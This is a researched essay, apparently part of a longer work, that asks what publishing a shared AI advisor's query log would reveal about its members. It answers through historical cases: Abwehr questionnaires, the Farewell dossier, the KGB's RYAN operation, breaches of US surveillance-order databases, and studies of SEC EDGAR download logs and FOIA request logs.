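Tricycle was Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav businessman. The Germans approached him in Belgrade in 1940, and he reported this to the British, who encouraged him to play along. He reached England that December. The Abwehr soon thought so highly of him that it decided to send him to the United States to build a new spy network, because it had lost most of its old one there.

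Popov left Lisbon for America on 10 August 1941. He carried a questionnaire that the Germans had photographed and shrunk to dots, later called microdots, that could pass as full stops. The FBI enlarged the dots and recovered the whole text. On 19 August MI5 received copies from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Twenty Committee heard the questionnaire read out, and its members from the armed services received translations.

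Popov's questionnaire filled about three typed sheets, and about a third of it concerned Hawaii. He was to find out where the navy and army stored ammunition there, and whether the army kept its reserve in a particular crater. The Germans named several airfields and wanted the positions of the hangars, workshops, bomb stores and fuel, with sketches if possible. At Pearl Harbor, the base of the US Pacific Fleet, they asked about the piers, workshops and fuel installations, the dry dock under construction, the submarine station, the minesweepers, the progress of dredging, the depth of water and the number of anchorages. The rest of the questionnaire dealt with convoys, shipbuilding, tanks, war finance, aircraft production and pilot training.

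Masterman thought the important thing was that the questions about Hawaii were more specific than the others. The Germans wanted exact positions there, whereas their other questions were general or statistical, such as how many bombers America built each month. He called it a fair deduction that Pearl Harbor would be the first place attacked if the United States went to war, and that plans for the attack were well advanced by August 1941. Japan attacked on 7 December. Masterman thought the Americans were responsible for interpreting the questionnaire, but that the British, who knew better than they did how far the Germans trusted Popov, should have risked a snub by pointing out what the questions might mean.

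He also concluded more generally that a questionnaire is worth more as intelligence once its recipient has won the sender's trust. Cowden describes a later case that supports this. In 1944 the Americans turned Juan Frutos, a German agent in Cherbourg, and as the Abwehr's regard for him grew, it sent him more searching questionnaires on Allied naval activity. Questions put to a shared advisor should likewise reveal more once its members have learned to trust it.

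### Whether the questionnaire was a warning

Masterman wrote all this after the attack. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the standard argument against judging such evidence in hindsight. She held that the Americans had plenty of signals before the attack, but that these were mixed in with a mass of other information, which she called noise, much of it pointing to different targets. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack.

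Her case is stronger because it includes a more pointed question than any of Popov's. On 24 September 1941 Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The Americans had decrypted and translated the message by 9 October. It came from the country that would make the attack and concerned the ships it would sink. Officers in Washington still attributed it to Japanese thoroughness or a wish for shorter reports. Tokyo was also asking about shipping at Manila, Panama and ports on America's west coast. If that message did not alert them, Popov's questionnaire probably would not have either.

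Masterman could fairly reply that his deduction rested on a contrast within the document, which anyone could have seen in August. But the Abwehr routinely asked detailed questions about sites. In February 1941 it had asked Popov himself for sketches of two Vickers sites in England. The other American questions were also not all as vague as Masterman suggests. One asked what part five named government corporations were playing in financing rearmament, and nobody has inferred a plan to attack them. A reader would have had to compare the Hawaiian section with other questionnaires of the period to tell whether it was unusual, and Masterman doesn't make that comparison.

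The questionnaire also matches the actual raid less closely than people tend to assume. Japanese aircraft attacked the warships and the airfields, and left the fuel tanks, the submarine base and most of the repair shops almost untouched. The Germans asked about all of these, but not about which ships were in harbour or when. Their questions would have suited a general file on the base at least as well as a plan for that attack. People who read the questionnaire as a warning can point to its question about the depth of water, because the harbour was shallow and the Japanese had to adapt their torpedoes to it. But that question comes directly after one about dredging, and any naval staff asking about dredging might also want to know the depth.

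The German question about torpedo nets would seem to concern Pearl Harbor only to someone who knew of the later torpedo attack there. Loftis, in *FBI Skullduggery*, and Kross, in a popular history of the affair, both include the nets among the things the Germans wanted to know about Pearl Harbor. In the version of the questionnaire that Masterman printed, the nets come under a separate heading, and the question is about nets that British and American ships carried at sea and how much these slowed the ships down. That mattered to Germany's own submarines, and according to Cowden the Abwehr was still asking Frutos about merchant ships' nets in November 1944.

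Germany had no means of attacking Hawaii, so Masterman's deduction works only if the Germans were asking on Japan's behalf, as Kross says they were. Germany and Japan did share intelligence. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* describes a Japanese report from Berlin in December 1940, according to which the German navy had just handed over minutes of a British War Cabinet meeting about operations against Japan. This makes a Japanese request plausible but doesn't show that there was one, and Japan already had its own naval spy at the Honolulu consulate. States that share an advisor could also ask questions for an ally, and readers of the log would then attribute the plan to the wrong state.

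Kross adds that the FBI had found the same material five months earlier in the room of another German agent. If he is right, the FBI had a second reason to take notice, but German interest in Hawaii would date from March 1941 or before. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, had proposed the raid on Pearl Harbor only in January, and the naval staff in Tokyo did not approve it until October. German interest that early would make the questionnaire weaker evidence that Japan's plan was far advanced by August.

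Much of the later argument has been about J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director. *Catastrophe or Conspiracy*, a historical essay on the attack, suggests that Roosevelt might have had a warning if one of his chief intelligence sources had shown more imagination. Loftis is far harsher, asking in his subtitle whether Hoover was criminally negligent or treasonous. An FBI assistant director sent Hoover the text of the questionnaire on 19 August. Hoover later sent the White House enlarged microdots about aircraft production and pilot training, but left out the ones about Hawaii.

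Hoover's covering letter, which the historians John Bratzel and Leslie Rout published in 1982, presented the dots as an example of how German spies received their messages. By that account, he chose them to illustrate a technique and may have given little thought to their content. That would be a poor excuse, but it would not be treason. Thomas Troy, a historian of American intelligence, defended Hoover in *The British Assault on J. Edgar Hoover* (1989). The British are poorly placed to accuse him, since they had the same text on the same day and did not press the point. Kross reports that Hoover believed Popov was still working for the Germans. If so, Hoover had grounds to wonder whether the Germans had written the questionnaire for him to read.

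The questionnaire shows that somebody in Berlin, or somebody Berlin wished to please, cared much more about Hawaii than about most of America. That would have justified telling the commanders there about it, though it did not show who would attack, when or how. It would have looked more serious beside Tokyo's September message, because two governments had asked about the same harbour within a few weeks. But the FBI did not receive the Japanese decrypts, which went to only a few offices, and apparently nobody compared the two. Publishing only the questions put to the advisor would at least avoid this failure, since every member would see every question in one place.

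### Checking the readings

Decrypted messages, which Masterman calls secret sources, showed the British that the agents' reports were reaching Berlin and that the Germans believed them. He admits that even with this help, German intentions that seemed perfectly clear in retrospect were less clear at the time. He also says that early in 1942 the people who knew the system best felt that others paid too little attention to what could be learned from the questionnaires. The evidence that German questions revealed German intentions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the British made much use of them.

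The Germans also did not know that the British were reading their questions. If they had known, they could have kept asking about the poles at Folkestone for years after giving up the invasion, and kept British troops on the coast with a few radio messages. This would have been useful to Hitler, who continued preparations for a landing after October 1940 partly to maintain pressure on Britain. Each decoy question would have taken up only the time of an Abwehr agent. Members sharing the advisor would know that rivals were reading their questions, so they could send decoys too.

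By 1942 the Germans were asking above all about British offensives. They wanted to know about troop concentrations, cancelled leave and gatherings of small craft, and they asked at length about gliders and parachute troops. They also tried to work out how the British army was organised. The British could check these questions unusually well because they had captured a German handbook on the British army, dated April 1942. By comparing it with the questions, they saw that the Abwehr was trying to fill the gaps in the handbook, and so learned where they could deceive it.

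A question sent to the agent Dragonfly on 18 October 1942, three weeks before the Allies landed in North Africa, needed even less interpretation. The Germans asked whether he thought a new operation was being prepared, and if so whether it was for the Atlantic or Africa. They clearly expected something but did not know where. Dragonfly replied that several soldiers expected an attack on the north coast of France, like the recent Dieppe raid but bigger.

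## Collection lists and surveillance targets since the Cold War

MI5 had to interpret questions that Germany sent to agents whom Britain controlled. In three later cases, outsiders obtained, or may have obtained, requests that governments had sent to their own officials or to companies. A list of technology for Soviet spies to acquire showed what Soviet industry lacked, and KGB orders to watch for a nuclear attack showed what Soviet leaders feared. Surveillance orders held by Google and American telephone companies could have shown China which of its spies the United States had noticed.

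### What Soviet industry lacked

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T, a branch of the KGB that gathered Western science and technology. Its officers abroad, called Line X, worked from collection requirements, an intelligence service's instructions to its agents on what to find out. Two state bodies, one responsible for science and the other for military industry, supplied them. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who assessed what Line X collected, volunteered to spy for France and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. The French code-named him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

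*The Farewell Dossier*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes what the Americans did with the papers. Gus Weiss, who wrote it, worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff and was one of the first to read them. They covered the directorate's goals, achievements and unmet objectives. Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, and the West had lost secrets in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

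The general weakness was already known from a study that Weiss ran in 1973 and 1974, which concluded that the Soviet Union was short of computers and of the money to import many. President Nixon then barred the sale of the most powerful machines. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected an organised Soviet campaign to steal the technology instead, but intelligence officials told them there was no evidence of one. Vetrov's papers supplied the evidence and showed item by item where the Soviet Union was weak. Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, confirmed the weakness in 1994, when he wrote that the country had been 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics.

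The most useful part of the list was what Line X had failed to obtain. Someone who had the list but no record of what Line X had obtained would have counted many things the Soviets already had as weaknesses. Readers of the advisor's query log would have this problem with every entry, because a good answer may remove the weakness that prompted the question. Once the coastal state knows how to stretch its diesel, a rival planning around a 41-day supply is using an outdated figure. A request may also reflect no weakness. A country might want the plans of a rival's radar to copy it or to evade it, and only the first suggests that its own radar is poor.

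In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply what Line X was looking for, altered so that it would seem genuine at first and fail later. He argued that the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything Line X collected. Casey agreed. The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI ran the operation, and American companies helped prepare the goods. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Without Vetrov, the CIA could still have made faulty chips, but it would not have known which ones the Soviets wanted.

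The best-known story about the operation is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region replied that the only explosion there that year was small and was caused by bad construction. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion, although he had every reason to include one. His claims should also be treated with some caution, since he was describing the success of a plan he had proposed.

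He also credits the Farewell papers with the collapse of Line X in Europe, after NATO governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. But the papers included the names of more than 200 Line X officers, which would have led to the expulsions even without a list of wanted technology.

Members of a shared advisor could tamper with whatever another member bought after consulting it, even if none of them had the secret control needed to doctor its answers. If a member asked which pumps would keep an ageing refinery running, a rival that made pumps would know which model to tamper with.

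### What Moscow feared

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would jointly look for signs of it in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a CIA-published study that gives only its author's views, traces the orders that followed. KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and elsewhere received the first requirements that November. In February 1983 headquarters sent a more urgent set, marked "strictly personal" for the head of each station. The British learned of the operation from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the London station who was secretly working for them.

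Headquarters assumed that even a secret decision to attack would set off consultations and preparations that an outsider could see. It told the stations to watch government and military sites, meetings between NATO allies, and changes in how NATO's communications networks operated. It also told the London station to monitor the price that blood banks paid donors, which it expected to rise as they stocked up for a war. But British blood donors are unpaid, so the order showed not only that Moscow feared an attack but also how little somebody there knew about Britain.

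The orders were less clear about what the Soviets would do if they found the signs. The February cable linked the new urgency to the American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany, which the KGB expected to reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. Headquarters said it wanted time for "retaliatory measures", but Fischer suspects that the repeated demand for warning at a very early stage suggests a plan to destroy the Pershings before they could be fired. That is plausible, but a frightened government could also use early warning to get its leaders into shelters, and East Germany built five command bunkers in 1983. A rival that read the RYAN orders and correctly concluded that the Soviets were afraid would still have had to guess whether the fear made a Soviet attack more likely.

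Asking for alarming signs also affected the reports that came back. Gordievsky and Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, both discounted the threat. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the work a burdensome waste of time, but he followed orders and set up a round-the-clock situation centre for it. In *KGB: The Inside Story*, Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew described a vicious circle in which officers reported details that alarmed headquarters but not the officers themselves, and headquarters then demanded more. According to Shvets, information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes a network so primed to report suspicious activity that it could easily have raised a false alarm.

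By Gordievsky's account, the worst example came in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Headquarters wrongly told its stations in Western Europe that American forces there had gone on alert, and asked them to confirm this. It also asked them to assess whether the reason was the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Lebanon, upcoming army manoeuvres, or the start of a countdown to war. All three explanations presupposed that the alert was real. Fischer points out that this message is missing from the RYAN cables Gordievsky later published, so the story depends on his memory.

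An advisor with no career to protect might reply that there was no alert. It would have a harder time with a member that asked only for signs of an attack and never how common those signs were in peacetime. Even if every answer were accurate, the member could end up more frightened than the facts justified.

British officials took the fear seriously earlier than American officials did. They told an American journalist that the KGB was exploiting, and perhaps manipulating, bluster in Washington to exaggerate the threat for its own bureaucratic ends. They wanted the Americans to stop helping the hawks in Moscow. Margaret Thatcher, who already thought American policy too risky, gave a speech in Washington in September 1983 calling for a more accommodating approach. Fischer leaves open whether the British were interpreting Gordievsky's reports or using them to win an argument, though they could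 easily have been doing both.

Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, at first took the reports for Soviet scare tactics. Reagan himself was less sure, and asked him early in 1984, "Do you suppose they really believe that?" That May, American intelligence agencies judged in an estimate that the Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda, because the Soviet Union had not brought its forces as a whole to combat readiness. This was a reasonable argument from silence, since a government that expected an attack would normally prepare for one. But it counts only against the belief that war was imminent, and Soviet leaders could have been badly frightened of an attack they didn't expect soon.

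The doubts lasted for years. After Gordievsky escaped to the West in 1985, a senior American expert on the Soviet Union told him that RYAN had been only a deception exercise. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded in a secret review that the fear had probably been real and the estimates of 1984 overconfident. In 1997 Fischer also found the fears genuine, but exaggerated. It is still unclear how high in the Soviet leadership they reached. One American expert questioned several senior Soviet political and military officials, and none of them had heard of Able Archer.

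The May 1984 estimate did not mention RYAN by name, and it assessed public statements that Moscow had meant Americans to hear. Gordievsky's cables were better evidence because Moscow did not expect the British to read them. Under questions-only publication, a frightened member's questions would look more like the public statements. If it asked the advisor whether a neighbour was about to attack, the neighbour would read the question and could dismiss it as theatre, as McFarlane did. A sincere question would then fail to warn the neighbour, which might otherwise have acted more carefully.

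### Which spies the Americans had noticed

A surveillance order discloses knowledge more directly than the Soviet lists or the RYAN cables. When a court orders Google to hand over the messages in an email account, the order identifies the account. If a Chinese intelligence officer uses that account, anyone in Beijing who sees the order learns that the Americans suspect him. China could then bring him home, have him destroy evidence, or keep him in place to mislead whoever is watching. It might also conclude that officers whose accounts don't appear in such orders are safe, but the FBI can watch people without Google's help.

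A wiretap order on such a list is strong evidence that the government suspects the target. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a judge who authorises the wiretapping of a suspected spy must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order for a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone line dials, is weaker evidence. In a criminal case, the government only has to certify that the records are likely to be relevant to an investigation, so they might include people who aren't suspects, such as a suspect's dentist.

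The first known case of this kind began with an intrusion that Google disclosed in 2010. Google said at the time that attackers had stolen intellectual property and partly compromised the email accounts of some human rights activists, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese hackers who breached Google in 2010 gained access* (2013). In May 2013 the Washington Post, citing current and former officials, reported that the attackers had also reached a database of surveillance orders covering several years (carried in The Japan Times, 2013). The database held thousands of court orders to monitor suspects' email and classified orders against foreign targets, according to TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets*.

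Based on what the attackers had reached, the officials believed that the attackers wanted to find out which Chinese operatives were under surveillance. It was unclear how much the attackers had discovered, and the story did not rest on any public statement by Google about the database. iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* adds that a Microsoft executive's remarks a month earlier seemed to corroborate the story, though the remarks could not establish what anyone had taken from Google.

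The evidence about the telephone companies is firmer, because the government put some of it on record. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several carriers, stolen customers' call records and copied some information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" that courts had approved. The FBI repeated the finding the following April, when it asked the public for tips about the group, known as Salt Typhoon. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the group had broken into at least nine American carriers.

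In the official wording, information subject to a request most naturally means the data that a court told a carrier to hand over, such as a suspect's call records. The hackers may have copied that data without seeing a full list of targets, though even a partial copy could reveal whose records the police wanted. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious about how far the hackers got, writing only that they "may have" entered the system that carriers maintain for court-approved access, as the law-firm blog Alston Privacy notes. Fortune (2024) took the FBI's remarks to suggest that the hackers might have been after surveillance under FISA, but also reported that the true scale of the operation was unknown.

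A more recent breach hit the FBI itself, which began investigating abnormal activity on one of its systems on 17 February 2026. The system was unclassified but held the results of pen registers and personal details about people under investigation, according to the notice to Congress described in Associated Press' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). In April the FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm. Thomas (2026) reports in *FBI Warns Congress* that several outlets, citing unnamed officials, had named China as the suspect, and that the FBI had not said in detail what the intruders saw.

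Intruders in all three breaches could have learned a great deal from the requests, but the public record doesn't show that they did. No official account identifies a Chinese agent who got away because of a breach. The danger for members of a shared advisor is still clear. If a member asked whether a particular diplomat's travel looked like a spy's, publishing only the questions would reveal the suspicion to the diplomat's government. AI companies that can read their users' prompts already hold similar material.

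### The cases that stay secret

Weiss could publish the Farewell story in 1996 because he thought the operation had worked and because the Soviet Union no longer existed. An officer who had misread a captured list in 1982 would have had less to write about, and the CIA would have had less reason to publish his account. Historians know mainly about intelligence failures that had large consequences. They kept studying RYAN because the misunderstanding might have led to nuclear war, and they would probably have ignored a similar misunderstanding about a minor issue such as fishing rights.

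An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose intelligence services draw one conclusion from each of 300 captured lists, and 100 of the conclusions are right. If the services eventually disclose one success in ten and one failure in a hundred, the public hears of ten successes and two failures. Captured lists then seem to give the right answer 83% of the time, when the true rate is 33%.

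Governments also hide successes, especially while a source is still useful, so the bias need not always run in this direction. A foreign service that had learned from Google's database which of its officers were under suspicion would have kept quiet about it. Victims also disclose little. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) observe in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that breaches of the FBI's systems rarely become public. According to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, CISA kept a government-commissioned 2022 report on the weakness of American telephone networks from the public for four years.

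Like the wartime questionnaires, these cases show that a reader can sometimes infer an asker's weaknesses, fears and knowledge from requests alone, but not how often the reader would be right. Estimating that would require a complete set of requests, including the dull ones, and a record of what each asker did next.

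## What published request logs have revealed in finance and government

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has published a nearly complete record of requests for documents on EDGAR, its free public database of company filings. Publicly traded companies must file their accounts, notices of important events and reports of their executives' share dealings with the SEC. EDGAR's servers log every request. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a web page since updated, offers the logs for download in two sets, covering January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025.

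The filings are public, so the log adds only who was interested in which company, and when. A download reveals less than a question to the advisor, because it shows the subject but not what the reader wanted to know. But large American investment managers must report their shareholdings every quarter, so researchers can compare what a firm looked up with how its holdings then changed, much as bond dealers can compare requests for prices with trades.

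### Putting names to masked addresses

The older log identifies each user by an internet address, which consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. The SEC published the first three numbers and replaced the fourth with a three-letter code. According to the SEC's description of the data, each code stands for the same number in every file. This consistency let researchers follow one address for years and also break the code.

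Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *IQ from IP*, decoded the masked addresses in EDGAR's log by comparing them with the full addresses in another busy website's visitor log. If 1.1.1.aaa had visited EDGAR and 1.1.1.111 had visited the other site, they counted one vote for aaa meaning 111. A single vote is weak evidence, because other addresses beginning with 1.1.1 may also have visited the site, but over many matches the right number gets the most votes. For 236 of the 256 codes, the number with the most votes was not the top choice for any other code, and the researchers identified the remaining 20 by elimination. They then looked up which organisation held each address and matched the names by hand to a list of large investment managers, which gave them the search records of 779 institutions.

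In *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018) identified 557 hedge funds without the masked fourth number of the IP address. A hedge fund often registers all 256 addresses that share the same first three numbers. Where a fund held only some of them, the other holders often had nothing to do with finance. The mask hid a user among at most 256 addresses, which is little protection when the user's employer holds most of them.

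Both methods identify the firm but not the person who made the request. They also miss anyone who searched from home or read the same filings through a commercial service such as Bloomberg. An investor could have used either route to hide its interest in a company, but members of a shared advisor would have no other source for answers that only a superhuman system could give.

### One activist's next target

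An activist investor buys a large stake in a company and presses its managers for changes. In the years the older log covers, an investor who wanted to influence a company had ten days to disclose its stake after acquiring more than 5% of the shares. The share price usually jumps when the stake is disclosed, so anyone who knows the target beforehand can make money.

Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, looked for outsiders who seemed to know. Their sample was 1,286 campaigns by 236 activists between 2005 and June 2017. For each one, they examined who had downloaded the target's annual reports, quarterly reports or shareholder-voting documents after the activist passed 5% and before it disclosed this. They called an address suspect if it met three conditions:

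- It had looked up at least two targets of the same activist during these windows.
- It had shown no interest in those companies in the 50 days before each window.
- It belonged to an investment firm or investment bank other than the activist and its declared partners.

They also excluded web-crawling programs, and campaigns in which a merger or an earlier fight over the board might have prompted the searches. In one case, which they disguised, someone using an investment firm's internet address opened the accounts of a company that had not been looked up from that address for months. A few days later, an activist disclosed a 6.9% stake in the company and the shares rose by about 11%. Within a year, someone using the same address suddenly started looking up a second company, just before the same activist disclosed a stake in it.

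Such cases were rare. On average, 38 addresses looked up a target's main filings during the window, making about 48,700 pairs of address and target in the sample. Only 120 of these pairs met all three conditions, and they involved 90 campaigns, or 7% of the total. Flugum and colleagues think they missed many informed investors because their conditions were strict and they could see only searches made on EDGAR.

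With so many pairs, some addresses would meet the conditions by chance. To estimate how many, Flugum and colleagues repeated the procedure where there was no campaign to discover. They found 36 suspect campaigns when they moved every window back a year, and 15 when they replaced each target with a similar company that no activist had approached. If chance produced as many matches in the real data, between a sixth and two-fifths of the 90 campaigns would be false alarms. Two-fifths is probably an overestimate, because in ten of the 36 cases the activist already held shares in the company and other investors may have noticed. Masterman gives no comparable estimate for the German questionnaires.

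Other results make it unlikely that all the matches were due to chance. The suspect addresses looked up only about 0.1% of other activists' targets during the equivalent windows, so they weren't just good at spotting companies in trouble. In campaigns with a suspect address, an extra 0.3% to 0.5% of the target's shares changed hands each day before the disclosure. Flugum and colleagues could match the firms behind the addresses to quarterly shareholdings in 51 of the 90 campaigns. These firms were about 15% more likely than other institutions to have increased their stake in the target.

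The most obvious explanation is that the activist told them. An activist that wants to replace directors needs other shareholders' votes, and a friendly firm that buys early will probably vote with it. Activists with a suspect address in their campaign were more likely to start a fight to replace directors and to win it. They had also done most of their own buying before the first suspicious download, as one would expect if they waited to share their plans until doing so could no longer raise the price they paid. But Flugum and colleagues say they can't be certain how the firms found out. Some firms may have tracked activists professionally and picked up faint signs of a campaign without a tip.

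This is the only one of the four studies here in which searches revealed a single actor's plan, and that actor had not made them. A firm gave away the activist's intentions by looking up a company's accounts. Similarly, an ally's questions to a shared advisor could expose a user who had confided in that ally, even if the user had asked nothing.

The study also depended on hindsight, because Flugum and colleagues identified the suspect addresses by looking at which companies the activists went on to target. A sudden download by a suspect address was more likely than other downloads to come within ten days before a disclosure by one of the linked activists. But this was not a true forecast, because the suspect addresses had been identified partly from these same downloads. Someone reading the log in real time would have had to see an address match an activist's targets once or twice before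 its next search was informative. Nobody outside the Commission could read the log in real time, because the Commission published it quarterly with a six-month delay.

### Habits and averages

The other three studies found tendencies across a large number of searches. Chen and colleagues studied institutions' downloads of the filings in which executives and directors report trades in their own company's shares. From 2004 to 2015, institutions kept returning to the same companies. An institution normally had about a 5% chance of downloading such a filing in a given quarter. If it had downloaded one for the same company in the previous quarter, the chance was 41 percentage points higher, or about 26 points higher after allowing for differences between portfolios and between companies. A manager who had checked on a particular executive was also likely to check on the same one again.

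Institutions also tended to copy the people they followed. When a followed insider bought shares, the chance that the institution would buy more of a stock it already owned rose by 15%, from 51% to about 59%. A rival that predicted a purchase each time would still have been wrong about two times in five. The copied purchases beat the institutions' other purchases by three percentage points a quarter after adjustment for risk, although this result is only just statistically significant. The log therefore showed very clearly which insiders an institution was watching, and so something of its priorities, but was only a weak guide to its next trade.

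Crane and colleagues found that hedge funds that opened at least one filing on EDGAR in a month earned higher risk-adjusted returns the next month than funds that opened none. The difference was about 1.5% a year. Individual funds also did better after months in which they used EDGAR than after months in which they didn't, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to better-run funds reading more.

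A fund's downloads of a company's filings predicted that the company would soon announce an unscheduled event, as well as news of borrowing, bankruptcy, credit rating changes and legal action. Crane and colleagues think that many funds already had private information, perhaps from satellite images or mobile-phone data, and opened the filings to make sense of it. If so, a download was a sign of prior knowledge as well as curiosity. But the pattern holds only on average, and someone who saw a single fund open a single report couldn't have told whether news was coming or whether it would be good or bad.

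Crane and colleagues mention in a footnote that an institutional investor told them it had used the EDGAR logs to develop trading strategies. They don't say whether the strategies made money.

Li and Sun (2019), in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, counted how many different addresses looked up each company's filings in a month, without using names. A company's size, its trading volume, the number of analysts covering it and how much its share price fluctuated for company-specific reasons explained 55% of the variation in these counts between companies. Li and Sun treated the rest as abnormal interest and tested a strategy of buying the tenth of companies with the most of it and selling the tenth with the least. The strategy earned 0.59% to 0.80% a month after adjustment for risk.

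When each company was weighted by its market value, so that big companies counted for more, the gain fell to about 0.3% a month and was mostly indistinguishable from zero. Li and Sun attribute this to short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope that the price will fall. Most investors can sell only shares they own but can choose among thousands to buy, so a burst of research usually means that people are thinking of buying. Shares in big companies are easier to sell short, so a search for one of these companies is more ambiguous, like the coastal state's questions about the strait.

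Li and Sun's method first estimates how much interest a subject attracts when nothing unusual is going on, which intelligence analysts usually don't know. They could calculate this because their log contained more than 30 million addresses and covered thousands of companies over more than ten years. A shared advisor with a dozen members would produce far less data, and few of its subjects would be as easy to compare as company accounts are. A reader of its log could probably learn how often members asked about grain or shipping in an ordinary year, but would need much longer to learn the same about minehunters.

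### What the Commission no longer publishes

The older set of logs stops on 30 June 2017 and the newer one starts on 19 May 2020. The SEC says the data in between is "no longer available" and does not explain why.

The newer files also contain much less. According to the SEC's list of variables, they record only the time of each request and the location of the document, not the user's address. The Commission says the newer set differs because, "among other reasons", some data is no longer available and some is protected by the Freedom of Information Act. It doesn't say which reason applies to the addresses, or whether the research on investors' searches influenced their removal.

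The newer set also leaves out searches from the Commission's own addresses, again without a stated reason. The older set lacks them only for certain periods, when, according to the SEC, its staff's requests reached EDGAR by a different route. The later exclusion keeps some sensitive information private. A company that saw the regulator's staff opening its accounts from four years ago might guess that an investigation had begun. Crane and colleagues cite other researchers who used the older log to follow searches by the tax authorities, the Federal Reserve and the agency that insures bank deposits.

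Without addresses, nobody could repeat the studies of activists, fund managers and hedge funds on the newer data. Even Li and Sun's simple count would be impossible, because a researcher can't tell whether 50 downloads came from 50 investors or from one program. Deleting the addresses protected investors far better than masking them had, but it also removed most of what made the log informative. A shared advisor's log with the same deletions could show that somebody was asking about blockades without giving any member a reason to worry about one neighbour more than another.

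### Requests for government records

Many government request logs name the requester. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records. Almost every agency logs who requested what and when, according to MuckRock's *FOIA Log Explorer*, a searchable collection of these logs. Requesters include law firms, businesses, researchers and journalists.

In *FOIA, Inc*, law professor Margaret Kwoka (2016) studied request data from six federal agencies and found that commercial requesters outnumbered journalists and other watchdogs at some of them. Some companies requested records to resell at a profit. Kwoka (2022) later gave figures for 60 agencies, which received 577,892 requests in the 2016 financial year. Only 8% of these were commercial, two-thirds came from people seeking records about themselves, and nearly a quarter could not be classified. Business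 requests are therefore concentrated in agencies that hold information about companies, so a firm looking for its rivals' requests would know which agencies to check first.

PoliScio Analytics sells access to FOIAengine, a database that combines the request logs of more than 40 agencies and departments. IRE's *New member benefit will provide free access to FOIAengine* announced that investigative journalists could use it without charge, at which point it held over 230,000 requests made since 2021. PoliScio markets the database as competitive intelligence, which suggests that some companies want to read other people's requests. It is harder to find out how many do so and what they gain from it. The most detailed examples come from Law Street Media, which advertises the database in its articles and whose founder also co-founded PoliScio.

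Culper Research is a short-seller that publishes accusations against companies and profits if their shares fall. In late 2024 it accused Zeta Global, an advertising-technology company, of building its business on fraud, which Zeta denied, and the shares dropped sharply. Law Street Media's *How Private Detectives Use FOIA* describes the requests that then appeared in agencies' logs. On 12 December, three private detectives from separate agencies sent 22 requests to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. The next day, the Food and Drug Administration logged eight more. All of them concerned Culper, its founder, or a "Jeff Bourland" who had made earlier requests. Law Street Media presumes that Bourland was an alias of the founder, who did not answer its questions.

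The detectives were trying to find out what Culper knew by reading what it had asked for. Some of their requests also sought copies of whatever the FDA had given to Bourland, which is a real case of replay, with a government agency in place of the advisor. One detective also asked the SEC to explain why it had refused an earlier request from Culper on law-enforcement grounds. Such a refusal can suggest that an investigation is under way, so an asker who receives no documents may still learn something useful, and a rival who knows of the request may want to know about the refusal too.

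If the alias was Culper's, then Culper had some reason to hide its questions and failed to do so. Whoever hired the detectives hid more successfully. The timing suggests that somebody with an interest in Zeta was paying, and Law Street Media's account implies that companies under attack often hire detectives. But the client could have been Zeta itself, its lawyers, a large shareholder or another company that Culper had criticised. The logs also don't show whether the three detectives had one client or three. The subjects and dates of the requests revealed that a counterattack might be coming, but not who was behind it.

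Law firms conceal who wants the information in the same way, but more routinely. Law Street Media's *How Lawyers Use FOIA for Radically Different Agendas* counted 1,098 requests to the FDA from 368 law firms in 2025. A firm's name on a request usually shows that a client is interested in a product, but not which client. Law Street Media also notes that requesters may use false names, and that people who want records someone else has already requested may cite only a reference number, so readers have to find the original request to learn what the new one is about.

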